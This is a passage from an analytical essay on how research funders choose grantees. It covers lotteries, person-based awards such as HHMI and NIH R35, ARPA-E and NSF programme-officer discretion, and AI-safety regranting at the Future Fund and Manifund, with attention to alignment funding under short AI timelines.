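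A draw can still change what a funder supports, because it replaces the jury's order of preference within the pool. FWF could measure this by having the jury rank the pool before the draw, then comparing its top-ranked proposals with the winners. The closest available evidence is how applicants described their own projects. Among applicants the jury funded outright, 57 percent strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46 percent of those in the draw and 40 percent of those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the order could be due to chance, but nothing in these answers suggests that this jury avoided risk and needed a lottery to correct it.

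### What the winners achieve

Vingre and colleagues also found that citations varied more among researchers funded by 1000 Ideas than among those funded by FWF's ordinary project grants. After adjusting for average differences, the standard deviations were 3.01 and 2.45. They attribute this to the programme's funding and its tolerance of risk. But the standard deviations for unsuccessful applicants were similar, at 2.97 for 1000 Ideas and 2.52 for ordinary grants, so most of the difference was already present among the applicants. Vingre and colleagues read the lack of a significant difference between the unsuccessful groups as a sign that the two applicant pools were alike, although the gap was nearly as wide as between the funded groups.

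The failure rate also reflects the kind of project more than the lottery. In Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, the lead evaluator says that about a quarter of winners missed their original objectives. The evaluation itself gives 21 percent of the 56 who answered, but another 45 percent were still working on their projects. Among the rest, a main approach or hypothesis had failed in about 12 of 31 projects, or 39 percent. One would hope for such a rate in a programme that asks for risky ideas, but there is no comparable figure for ordinary grants, and scientists who expect a lenient funder may admit failure more readily.

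Money raised afterwards is an even weaker measure. FWF's reporting system attributes €47.5 million in later grants to 1000 Ideas projects, about three times what the programme spent. In the survey, the 12 winners who had already secured more money reported a total of €6.2 million. The first figure may include large collaborative grants only loosely connected to the original project, and the second omits winners who didn't answer the survey. Neither figure shows how much these researchers would have raised without the programme.

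Vingre and colleagues compared winners with unsuccessful applicants before and after the decision. Winners' papers became slightly more interdisciplinary, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. There was no clear effect on citations, but the 95 percent interval runs from a small loss to a gain of more than three quarters of the average, so the study can't rule out a large benefit. The study also counts the jury's favourites as winners and all unsuccessful applicants as losers. The two groups' work might have diverged even without the grants, and comparing only the winners and losers of the draw would have avoided that problem.

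#### What a comparison within the draw could show

Philip Clarke, a health economist at Oxford, has worked on evaluating the New Zealand grants and is helping to assess the British Academy's. He hopes to learn whether a grant helps researchers stay in academia, publish more, gain citations or win other grants, according to a column reposted by the Scottish Community Alliance.

The British Academy's trial should be large enough to give a useful answer. About 60 percent of some 900 applications a round pass the threshold for entering the draw, and the Academy was funding about 27 percent of all applications. Six rounds would produce roughly 1,450 winners and 1,800 losers, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. With 40 winners and 40 losers, the effect would have to be more than six times as large to have the same chance of being detected, so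 finding no effect in a trial that small would rule out only a very large benefit.

A null result can also have other causes. Losers may find money elsewhere or do the work anyway, which makes the two groups more alike. In the 1000 Ideas survey, 56 percent of winners said their project wouldn't have happened without the grant, while 15 percent said it would have gone ahead, in some cases smaller or later. The researchers may also have counted papers too early, as the British Academy recognised when it extended its trial to 2028. And a £10,000 grant could be too small to change a career, even if one of £200,000 would.

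To learn whether a lottery picks better or worse researchers than a panel would, a funder needs to compare the people it drew by lot with the people its panel chose. Comparing lottery winners with losers can't show this. Both Experiment! and 1000 Ideas produced the groups needed for the first comparison.

The difference would be hard to detect, however. Suppose the Austrian jury funds the top 5 percent outright, the draw covers the next 10 percent, and the jury's judgement has a validity of 0.2. The jury's choices would then be only about 0.15 standard deviations better than the winners of the draw. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, FWF would need about 700 projects of each kind. At the present rate, that would take about 65 calls.

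### Fairness, reputation and feedback

In the Austrian survey, 81 percent of winners found the draw acceptable for 1000 Ideas, compared with 57 percent of unsuccessful applicants. Anonymous review was more popular in both groups, at 97 and 85 percent. Support for the draw fell when Vingre and colleagues asked about larger, conventional grants, for which many people thought a researcher's record and ability to deliver should count.

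Both groups worried most about quality, and about half of each thought that a draw raised the risk of funding poor projects. Stigma seems to be a smaller concern, since 22 percent of winners and 30 percent of the others associated the draw with less prestige. The Austrian and Volkswagen schemes both reduce the risk of stigma by not telling winners whether the jury or the draw selected them. This also means that winners chosen by the jury can't say so.

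A draw can make rejection more informative if the funder tells applicants how far they got. FWF gives short comments to those who lose the draw and lets them enter the next call. Of those who applied again, 17 percent sent the same proposal and 24 percent made only superficial changes, which is sensible when the proposal was already good enough and the applicant was unlucky. After an ordinary rejection, many would have spent weeks revising it. But about half of the 25 or so unsuccessful applicants who rated their feedback had no confidence that the assessment had been thorough or unbiased.

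Funders may need to explain a draw in some detail, as the trial at Leeds shows. The university was distributing money to improve its research culture, and pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 new applications. Six passed on every question and won outright, 14 failed, and six entered a draw for the one remaining award. Before the draw, one applicant worried about which AI model would do the randomising and whether its training had biased it. The organisers actually used a short script that put six numbers in random order. The university then told the five losers that their proposals were fundable but that the money had run out.

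Davies and Ingram report modest gains in efficiency. Leeds needed 14 reviewers instead of 20 and received every review, whereas 15 had been missing the year before. But it also reduced the number of reviewers per application from three to two, so the gains were not all due to the draw. Some reviewers disliked having to answer yes or no. One noticed that every application they let into the draw reduced the chances of the others. A reviewer with a favourite therefore has a reason to fail its rivals. A threshold makes this kind of gaming easy, and nobody would see it in the draw.

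The organisers at Leeds also planned to check the results for imbalances in gender, race, disability and career stage, and to redraw if the results favoured a privileged group, though they didn't need to. The aim was benign, but applicants have to trust a funder not to misuse the right to redraw. Separate draws for different groups, announced in advance, would control the balance without that problem.

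Despite these doubts, funders that have tried lotteries tend to keep them. The British Academy extended its lottery, and FWF intends to continue 1000 Ideas with anonymous review and the option of a draw. *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from CoARA, an international coalition on research assessment, lists other funders that use lotteries in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and New Zealand, but none of them is an alignment funder. Alignment funders that tried a draw would find it harder to protect winners from stigma if, like Manifund, they published the reasons for each grant.

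## Grants to people instead of projects

When reviewers can't rank research plans reliably, a funder can use a lottery. It can also choose researchers instead of plans and let them decide what to work on. Judging researchers and giving winners this freedom are separate choices, and most of the evidence is about the freedom.

Reviewers who judge people rely on past work, references and sometimes an interview. Past work is harder to fake with a language model than a proposal is, although applicants can still exaggerate their part in a joint paper. Past work is also better evidence of ability than a plan, but only for people who have had the chance to do any.

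The NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for a particular project whose aims the applicant sets out in advance. The R35, a newer award from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) and a few other NIH institutes, has no specific aims and lets researchers change direction, as NIGMS's director, Lorsch (2023), explains.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and unanimously disliked the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He won the grant, put nearly all his effort into the third project against their advice, and later shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) points out that he would have lost his funding if the project had not succeeded before his renewal. But a determined scientist could evidently pursue a project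 the reviewers disliked even under a project grant, and we hear about Capecchi only because his project succeeded.

Manso's theory explains why most scientists would have taken the advice. Suppose a known method gives a useful result, worth 1, in 60 percent of years. A new method has a 30 percent chance of working, in which case it gives a result worth 3 every year. Over two years, the known method is worth 1.2 on average. Trying the new one and going back to the known one if it fails is worth 2.22. But a researcher who needs a result in the first year to keep the job has a 60 percent chance of keeping it with the known method and only 30 percent with the new one. The theory therefore implies that the way to encourage new methods is to tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give plenty of feedback.

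### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute came close to this approach in the 1990s. It usually appointed investigators for five years, while NIH R01 grants lasted three to five. It let 15.5 percent go after the first term and 28.3 percent of the rest after the second. Highly cited papers improved the odds of renewal only at the second review. Investigators who weren't renewed kept their funding for another two years.

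Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no data on the runners-up, so they compared the appointees with 393 winners of five early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were worth about a third of a typical R01, so the prizewinners still had to win other grants, mostly from the NIH.

To match the groups, they estimated each scientist's probability, p, of an HHMI appointment from highly cited papers as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, sex, degree, career stage and type of laboratory. They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners who were very unlikely to have been appointed. They then weighted the remaining prize winners by p/(1 − p), so one with a probability of 0.5 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after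 the appointments. The intervals in the table follow from their standard errors.

| Papers per year | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | 13% to 73% |
| Most-cited quarter | +31% | 5% to 63% |
| Most-cited 5 percent | +55% | 13% to 113% |
| Most-cited 1 percent | +97% | 23% to 215% |

The best-known result is that the number of top papers doubled, but the interval around that estimate leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The share of papers in the top 1 percent also rose, by about 40 percent, so the increase did not come only from writing more papers.

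Azoulay and colleagues also counted papers that did better than a scientist's best earlier paper (hits) or worse than the worst one (flops). Depending on the weighting, HHMI investigators had 35 to 43 percent more hits and 31 to 37 percent more flops. Azoulay and colleagues emphasise the flops because a jury that merely picked star scientists should not have produced more of them. But most of the extra flops may simply come from publishing more, since HHMI investigators also published about 25 percent more papers in the same comparisons and their flops per paper were only 4 to 9 percent higher.

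The evidence on new topics is clearer, although the change was modest. The subject keywords on HHMI investigators' papers were about 3 percent, or seven months, newer than those on the prize winners' papers. Both groups changed topics a great deal, HHMI investigators slightly more. Of the keywords on their later papers, 8.5 percent had already appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 percent for the prize winners.

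#### Why the cause is unclear

Juries had chosen both groups by judging the people rather than a particular project. The comparison therefore tests the grant terms, and can't show whether judging people finds better researchers than judging plans does.

Comparing HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists cannot show which of the grant terms mattered, because the HHMI investigators had more freedom, longer appointments, gentler first reviews, better feedback and more money all at once. Per dollar, they published no more papers than the NIH-funded scientists. They also applied for fewer R01 grants (3.2 each between 2003 and 2008, compared with 5.1 for the NIH-funded scientists), which left them more time for research.

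Prestige could have helped too, perhaps by attracting better students. HHMI laboratories trained an average of 1.1 future winners of the early-career prizes, compared with 0.2 for the control group. But prestige alone probably doesn't explain the extra citations, because an earlier study by Azoulay and others found that an HHMI appointment barely raised citations to papers the scientist had already published.

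Selection is the hardest explanation to rule out. The HHMI jury read nominees' research plans, which a count of past papers can't capture, and may have picked people who were about to do something important. The timing is weak evidence against this. If the jury had picked people on the verge of discoveries, the gap in output should have appeared early, but the two groups stayed close for three years after the appointments and separated only after four or five.

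A funder that copied only the freedom HHMI gives researchers, and offered it for just six months, would have little reason to expect the same results. Azoulay and colleagues also caution that the effect may not carry over to less exceptional scientists, and that good feedback takes a lot of eminent people's time.

### Pioneer, New Innovator and R35 awards

The NIH Director's Pioneer Award, whose early selection problems are described under nomination, also funds people rather than projects. It "seems to produce great results", according to Nintil, a blog about science and progress, but so would almost any award to people with outstanding records. The first three rounds had only 35 winners. A comparison with 35 similar scientists would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit were about two thirds of a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for any grant.

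The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute made a better comparison for the New Innovator Award, which the NIH modelled on the Pioneer Award but reserves for researchers within ten years of their degree or medical residency. It compared the 115 winners from 2007 to 2009 with 120 finalists who had scored well but did not win. The winners published in higher-impact journals. This is some evidence that the award helped, but reviewers presumably saw the winners as stronger candidates to begin with, and a journal's standing is a poor guide to the quality of any one paper in it.

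The R35 has the most data. In 2021, NIGMS, which calls its R35 programme MIRA, renewed 86 percent of the R35s that came up for renewal, compared with 45 percent of R01s, according to its *MIRA Renewals* (2022). But this difference is weak evidence about the research. The American Society for Cell Biology's *MIRA at three years* describes a plan to keep R35 renewal rates above those for R01s. Also, the established scientists up for renewal in 2021 had entered in the first two rounds, which admitted only well-funded ones.

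Papers are a better measure. *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) describes a comparison of R35 holders with matched R01 holders, which NIGMS presented at a 2022 meeting. Established scientists with R35s published more than their R01 counterparts, as did early-career scientists from the first rounds. Early-career scientists from later rounds published at the same rate as their counterparts, though they had had less time. R35 holders also applied for fewer grants from other parts of the NIH, so the award may have freed some of their time.

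Differences in funding again complicate the comparison. The typical early-career R35 paid $250,000 a year, 19 percent more than the typical R01. NIGMS's *Application, Review, Funding, and Demographic Trends for Maximizing Investigators’ Research Awards (MIRA)* (2019) shows that well-funded established scientists received annual budgets that were 12 percent lower on average but lasted five years instead of four. That adds up to 10 percent more money in total.

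Better evidence may never come, because the comparison group, early-career scientists with R01s, is disappearing. *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation* (Randolph, 2026) reports that more than 95 percent of NIGMS's new awards to early-career scientists are now R35s. The few who still get R01s are unlikely to be typical.

### Does judging people reward those already ahead?

The main objection to funding people is that a good record is partly the result of earlier funding. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) tested this with the Dutch research council's Veni grants, which go to researchers soon after their doctorate. They compared applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, who should have been about equally good. The winners later accumulated more than twice as much funding (*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*). By early 2018,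 they were 50 percent more likely to be professors, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a press release about the study.

Part of the gap arose because losers stopped competing. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the winners' later success came from what they had achieved with the first grant, so winning itself seems to have helped them. A British study of early-career medical grants, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026), is consistent with this. Winners later raised more money but did no better on other academic measures, except that women who won gained more citations and influence than women who lost.

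Losing a grant may even help scientists who carry on. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with others who narrowly won one. More than a tenth of those who missed left the NIH system for good, but the rest later outperformed the winners. If losing does help, past grants are a misleading sign of quality for funders to use.

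This problem also arises when funders judge projects, since Veni panels assess the proposal as well as the applicant. But a funder that judges only the person would have to ignore Ruta's loop check, the best part of her application.

The simplest remedy is a separate competition for beginners. NIGMS reviews early-career applicants for R35s separately because established scientists tend to get better scores. In 2021, 42 percent of early-career R35 applications succeeded, compared with 17 percent of early-career R01 applications. But these applicants are already in a position to run a laboratory, so an alignment funder would have to define a beginner much more broadly. Bol also suggests encouraging near-winners to apply again, which costs almost nothing and directly addresses their tendency to give up.

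Funders can also judge sample work, which doesn't require a track record. Ruta could spend a weekend running the loop check on a small model and send in the results, including what went wrong. Reviewers would learn how she thinks, and she wouldn't need a referee. But a weekend's work favours ideas that are quick to test.

#### Small first grants

A small grant lets a beginner build a record. Suppose 400 people apply to a funder with $1 million. The funder could give the best ten $100,000 each. If its review scores correlate at 0.2 with later quality, those ten would be about 0.47 standard deviations better than the average applicant. It could instead give the best 40 people $10,000 each, then give $100,000 each to the six who used it best. If the first results correlate at 0.5 with later quality, those six would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than average. Even at a correlation of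 0.3, they would be about 0.8 better.

The funder makes four fewer large grants, but it also gets whatever the 40 small ones produce. People who know they will be judged after three months may choose something safe. The funder can reduce this risk by asking what they tried and learned, and by telling them in advance that a well-run project that fails will count in their favour.

Emergent Ventures is the best-known scheme that gives small, speculative grants to people. The economist Tyler Cowen started it in 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Applicants fill in a short form, and Cowen decides quickly and largely by himself. A single judge can fund people a committee wouldn't agree on, but applicants have to suit that judge's taste. Cowen has published his opinions daily for years, so anyone can learn what he likes, which makes the selection easier to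 game.

The winners of Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures grants include impressive people, but apparently no one has published a comparison with the applicants it turned down. If a program funded 1,000 promising people and 2 percent of them would have done something remarkable anyway, it could list 20 successes without having made any difference. Cowen could learn more by following the applicants he nearly funded.

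### Grants to individuals in alignment

Many of the people the Long-Term Future Fund supported wanted time to retrain or a salary for independent research. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by Bergal, the fund's departing chair, reports that 34 of 211 applications received funding in 2020 and 263 of 878 in the year to March 2023. The later grants averaged about $35,000.

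A former fund manager commented on the post that managers had little time and relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, so they were much more likely to fund applicants they already knew. This is a clear example of the main objection to funding people, though here applicants benefited more from knowing the managers than from their achievements.

The fund has now closed. One successor, the Transformative AI Fund, makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, which at $8,000 a month would support one researcher for between five weeks and 19 months. Anthropic's fellowship pays much more per week but lasts only four months. MATS ran for ten weeks in autumn 2026. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS says about 80 percent of those who applied in recent cohorts got one. Fellows who get an extension have between 8 and 14 months in total.

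MATS fellowships fund people only in the sense that the programme selects applicants mainly on their ability. How much freedom fellows get depends on the mentor. In the autumn programme, the mentors of a stream on scheming (AI systems secretly working against their developers) set the direction themselves, while one biosecurity mentor offered wide latitude. Anthropic's mentors pitched projects, and fellows had about a week to try some before stating their preferences. Ruta might therefore win a place and still have to drop the loop check.

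HHMI investigators had already run laboratories and still received a lot of expert criticism. A newcomer with a year's salary and no mentor gets the same freedom but no feedback, and could spend most of the year on a mistake that an experienced colleague would have noticed in an afternoon. A funder that pays independent researchers should also pay someone to read their work every month or so. The reader should be free to criticise the research but have no say in whether the grant is renewed, or the researcher will feel obliged to take the advice.

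### Grant length and AI timelines

The HHMI results took four or five years to appear, and alignment researchers may not have that long. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is a more demanding milestone, so the forecasts are somewhat closer than they appear.

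For simplicity, the table assumes that human alignment research stops being useful once AI can do it, and that the chance of this happening is the same every year. The short view puts the median one year away, which is slightly cautious for the AI Futures Project. The long view puts it 13 years away, like Erdil's.

| Time until the research pays off | Chance it comes before automation, short view | Chance it comes before automation, long view |
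|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 97% |
| 1 year | 50% | 95% |
| 2 years | 25% | 90% |
| 4 years | 6% | 81% |
| 7 years | 1% | 69% |

On the short view, grants should last 6 to 12 months rather than five years, and go mostly to people who can already do the work, because a year of retraining would use up half of a newcomer's expected useful time. Decisions should also be fast. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days, so someone on a three-month grant would have had to apply for renewal after two months. Freedom to change direction becomes more valuable, since new models could make a plan obsolete within months.

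On the long view in the table, a year of retraining takes only 5 percent of the expected useful time, and awards of three to five years with a gentle first review look much better. But even Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would be better than any human expert before 2029, so the long view understates the chance of this in the next two years.

A funder that gave each view equal weight would estimate a 44 percent chance that work paying off in four years comes in time. That is high enough to justify some long awards, unless the funder is very confident in short timelines. The choice also depends on the kind of work. Research on how to check the first automated researchers has to be done before they arrive. On the short view, theory that AI could soon do better and more cheaply is a poor use of a long award.

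Funders who are unsure which view is right could fund people for a year at a time, renew most grants after a light review, and give anyone they drop three months' pay. If they drop one researcher in five, these final payments add about 5 percent to the cost of the first year. For someone like Ruta, who would have to give up her surveying work, the guarantee of that pay might determine whether she applies.

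## Regranting and individual discretion

Regranting gives many people the sort of power that Tyler Cowen has over Emergent Ventures grants. This could help unusual candidates, because regrantors may know people who would never apply, and only one regrantor has to like an idea for it to get money.

Regranting has a short history in AI safety. The best data on individual discretion come from science agencies that let their staff overrule reviewers or make grants without them.

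### Programme directors at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. A director picks a problem, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and invites proposals. About three outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5, and the applicants reply to the experts' criticisms. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

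Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with the reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals. They ranked each programme's proposals by average score and drew a funding line at the number the director had picked. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent had scored below the line. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69 percent, so their choices matched the scores only loosely.

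Directors also tended to prefer disputed proposals. Of two proposals with the same average score, one whose scores had a standard deviation one point larger was about 14 percentage points more likely to win. Ruta's scores of 10, 6, 5 and 5, halved to fit the five-point scale, would make her about 10 percentage points more likely to win than her rival, despite her lower average. Having a champion mattered most. A high top score raised a proposal's chances, and a low bottom score hardly reduced them. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the result for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for a high top score became stronger.

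Directors also wanted a mix of technical approaches, so they sometimes had reason to pass over the third-best version of a popular idea in favor of a lower-scoring proposal. This may explain some of the low-scoring winners.

The table compares funded projects that scored below the line with those that scored above it, after adjusting for programme, organisation type and award size. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

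| Outcome | Share of all projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Commercial progress, such as private funding or a new company | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that discretion brought in more uncertain and creative ideas without significantly reducing short-term performance, but their confidence intervals are wide enough to include a large loss or a large gain. One of their 15 comparisons was clearly unfavorable to the directors. Projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application. This may be because a harsh critic had noticed a real problem, but it could also be chance, given the number of comparisons.

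The bigger gap is that nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have performed. Equal results among the funded projects are also what one would expect if directors demanded a stronger case from a proposal with poor reviews, much as MATS fellows with weak coding scores probably had other strengths. So the data suggest that directors made their exceptions sensibly, but can't show that they chose better than the reviewers would have. (Kearney also works as an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.)

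ARPA-E's directors had written reviews and the applicants' replies in front of them. A typical regrantor has neither.

### Small grants without outside review

From 1990 to 2006, programme officers at the US National Science Foundation could make small exploratory grants without outside review. The limit was $200,000 for most of that time. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, examined the scheme, which made 4,972 grants worth $284 million. Researchers usually discussed an idea with an officer before sending in a proposal of a few pages. In 2005, 76 percent of these proposals succeeded, more than three times the rate for externally reviewed proposals, because the early conversations had filtered out most of the ideas unlikely to be funded.

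One grant supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore, before any peer-reviewed paper had suggested the idea. Another went to a researcher who suspected that gene activity in honeybees' brains affected the colony's behaviour, when few people thought bees were suitable for genomic research. Wagner and Alexander noticed that many of the successes borrowed a tool or concept from another discipline, as Ruta's loop check does. But those researchers already had careers in science, which probably made it easier to get an officer to listen.

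Wagner and Alexander judged that more than 10 percent of the grants led to transformative results. They had expected about 10 percent to have significant outcomes and 1 percent to have spectacular ones. Taken literally, their finding means that about 500 small grants transformed some part of science, which is hard to believe. The finding is based on citations, interviews and a survey of the grantees, with no comparison group. Only a quarter of the grantees said that an extremely important reason for using the scheme was that a panel might find their idea too risky, unconventional, new or controversial.

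The grants did work well as a first step towards larger ones. Among grantees known to have submitted a regular proposal based on their results, 73 percent had won funding and another 9 percent were waiting for a decision. Grantees whose first project failed were presumably less likely to apply, so these figures overstate how often an exploratory grant led to a larger one.

Officers could spend up to 5 percent of the agency's budget through the scheme, but a 2001 review found that they spent about 0.6 percent. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency didn't reward officers for taking risks. They also read the high success rate as a sign that officers were too cautious. But a low rate would have raised doubts about the officers' judgement, so it is hard to see what rate would have reflected well on them.

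### How a regranting programme works

The two main regranting programmes in AI safety belong to Manifund and the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched in 2022. Both had to choose regrantors, set their budgets, screen their grants and decide which regrantors to give more money.

Manifund (2025) looks for regrantors who have good taste in projects and can spend at least five hours a month on the work. It also wants them to cover different places, subjects and employers. It mostly avoids people who already make grants, because they can get their ideas funded elsewhere. The first ten regrantors for 2025 included people at Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and METR, and many had previously received Manifund grants. People like these know a lot about the field, but many probably know the same candidates.

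Budgets should depend on how much evidence the funder has about a regrantor. With $5 million, Manifund (2026) would start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 others on $50,000. That leaves about $1 million for top-ups and other costs. A newcomer's bad choices can then waste only $50,000, and the funder can give more to newcomers who choose well.

Regrantors can look for grantees among people they know, read proposals that anyone may post, or advertise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson advertised on his blog when he received $200,000 to give away through SFF (Aaronson 2022, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*). A regrantor can also approach someone who hasn't asked for anything. Future Fund (2022) describes a regrantor who came across a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the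 grant within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm. An open call could have reached him only if he had already been looking for such work.

The funder then screens each grant. The Future Fund checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. Manifund can veto any grant but defers strongly to the regrantor. In both programmes, central staff mostly look for reasons to stop a grant and leave the regrantor to judge its merits.

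Finally, the funder tops up some budgets and lets others run out. The public account of Neel Nanda, one of Manifund's regrantors, shows two deposits of $250,000, then smaller ones. It also shows that he has given away about $587,000, about a third of it in a single grant to the research organisation Forethought. Anyone can check what he funded but not what he turned down, so readers can't judge from the account how well he tells strong proposals from weak ones.

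The Future Fund also paid its regrantors, based on the volume and quality of their grants and on whether the fund itself later supported the projects they had funded. Paying for volume gives regrantors a reason to lower their standards. Paying for later support from the fund rewards them for spotting promising projects early, but it also encourages them to choose projects they expect the staff to like. This brings back some of the consensus filtering that regranting is supposed to avoid.

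### The Future Fund's three channels

The Future Fund simultaneously tried regranting, an open call and grants chosen by its staff. Its update covers late February to mid-June 2022.

| | Regrantors | Open call | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31m | $26–27m | $73m |
| Average size | about $185,000 | about $385,000 | about $2.9m |
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
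| For AI | 60 ($11m) | 15 ($5m) | 1 ($5m) |

Future Fund staff liked regranting best. They thought the regrants were about as good as their other grants, and that they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrant opportunities. Few regrants looked harmful. More than 30 helped people develop their skills or change career, including $37,500 for one person's AI safety research. Most regrants helped individuals, but three quarters of the money went to the 11 largest, so most of the funding supported organisations or large projects.

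The staff also estimated that about 80 percent of the regranted money went to projects they would probably have been happy to fund even without deferring much to the regrantor. So regranting helped mainly by finding projects the staff hadn't heard of. ARPA-E's directors, by contrast, took proposals from an open competition and judged them differently from the reviewers.

If most of the benefit comes from finding people, nominators without budgets might provide much of it. The Future Fund was in a position to test this because it assigned people partly at random to two roles. More than 100 were regrantors, and over 50 had no budget but could recommend grants through a quick form. The update doesn't compare the two groups' grants.

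#### What went wrong with the open call

The open call ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund supported 4 percent of them. Staff had hoped to attract people from outside their circles, such as technology founders who had read about long-term risks, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already working in the fund's areas or involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of the other applicants seemed to have tried to fit existing projects into categories that didn't suit them.

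The short deadline may have kept out people with full-time jobs, as a commenter on the update pointed out. Another commenter, who already had links to effective altruism and cryptocurrency, learned of the fund only in mid-April. So the result is weak evidence of what a longer, better advertised call would bring. This call had at least one success that matters for alignment, a $1.5 million grant for Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators.

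A single person's opinion mattered a great deal in the open call too. First reviewers gave 20 percent of applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund supported 18 percent of those, which made up about 60 of its 69 grants. Fewer than ten of the roughly 1,360 applications that scored lower were funded. An unusual proposal that failed to impress its first reader had almost no chance, whereas in a regranting programme another regrantor could still consider it.

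#### Time and effort

Staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call, and less than a quarter as much time per grant, because regrants were smaller. These figures include the work of setting up the programme, which the fund would not have to repeat.

However, the comparison covers only the fund's own team, and a commenter asked whether a similar estimate of value per hour had counted the regrantors' time. If 100 regrantors each spent five hours a month for ten weeks, that would be about 1,150 hours, which could easily cancel out the saving. But the open call also took up applicants' time. If the 1,700 applicants spent only five hours each, they used 8,500 hours, and all but 69 of them got nothing. Regranting therefore probably took less time overall.

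More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money. Most had joined in early April, so some may have been slow to start. Still, a programme with 100 regrantors may get its ideas from only a few dozen of them. A funder should count the active regrantors before claiming that the programme draws on many points of view.

The people who had designed the programme made all these judgements before anyone could see how the projects turned out. The three channels also funded different kinds of work, so even good outcome data would not have allowed a fair comparison. The fund planned a more systematic review in October 2022, but FTX's collapse that November ended the experiment.

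### Manifund and the Timaeus grant

Manifund has run an AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. If each spent five hours a month on it, they would have worked about 780 hours in total, less than half of one full-time job. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, since most people know of one or two neglected projects, but Manifund supports it only with examples.

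The most ambitious example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. Timaeus joined Resolution in 2026, shortly before Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the regrants would be worth if they had bought shares. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, a stake of $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million. Manifund concludes that this one grant more than repays its entire regranting budget to date, $5.2 million.

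The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is the base grant, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund also leaves out dilution, which shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own when a start-up sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself each year, three later rounds would have left the 2023 donors with about half their original share.

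| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 stake |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6m |
| Count only the base grant | $5.15m |
| Allow for dilution at 20 percent a year | $3.9m |
| Both of these changes | $2.6m |
| Credit Timaeus with 10 percent of Resolution | $3.8m |
| Credit Timaeus with 50 percent of Resolution | $19.1m |

How much credit Timaeus should get for Resolution is a matter of opinion. Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and considers a 20 percent share conservative. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from AISI, without mentioning Timaeus. If the share is below about 14 percent, even Manifund's method gives less than $5.2 million.

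#### Fundraising is a poor measure of value

A more basic problem is that a grant is money to be spent. A start-up's share price reflects the profits investors expect, whereas Resolution's $160 million is a cost that will be worthwhile only if the research is good. The grant shows that one funder thinks highly of the team. The calculation treats a larger grant as a greater success even if that funder is wrong.

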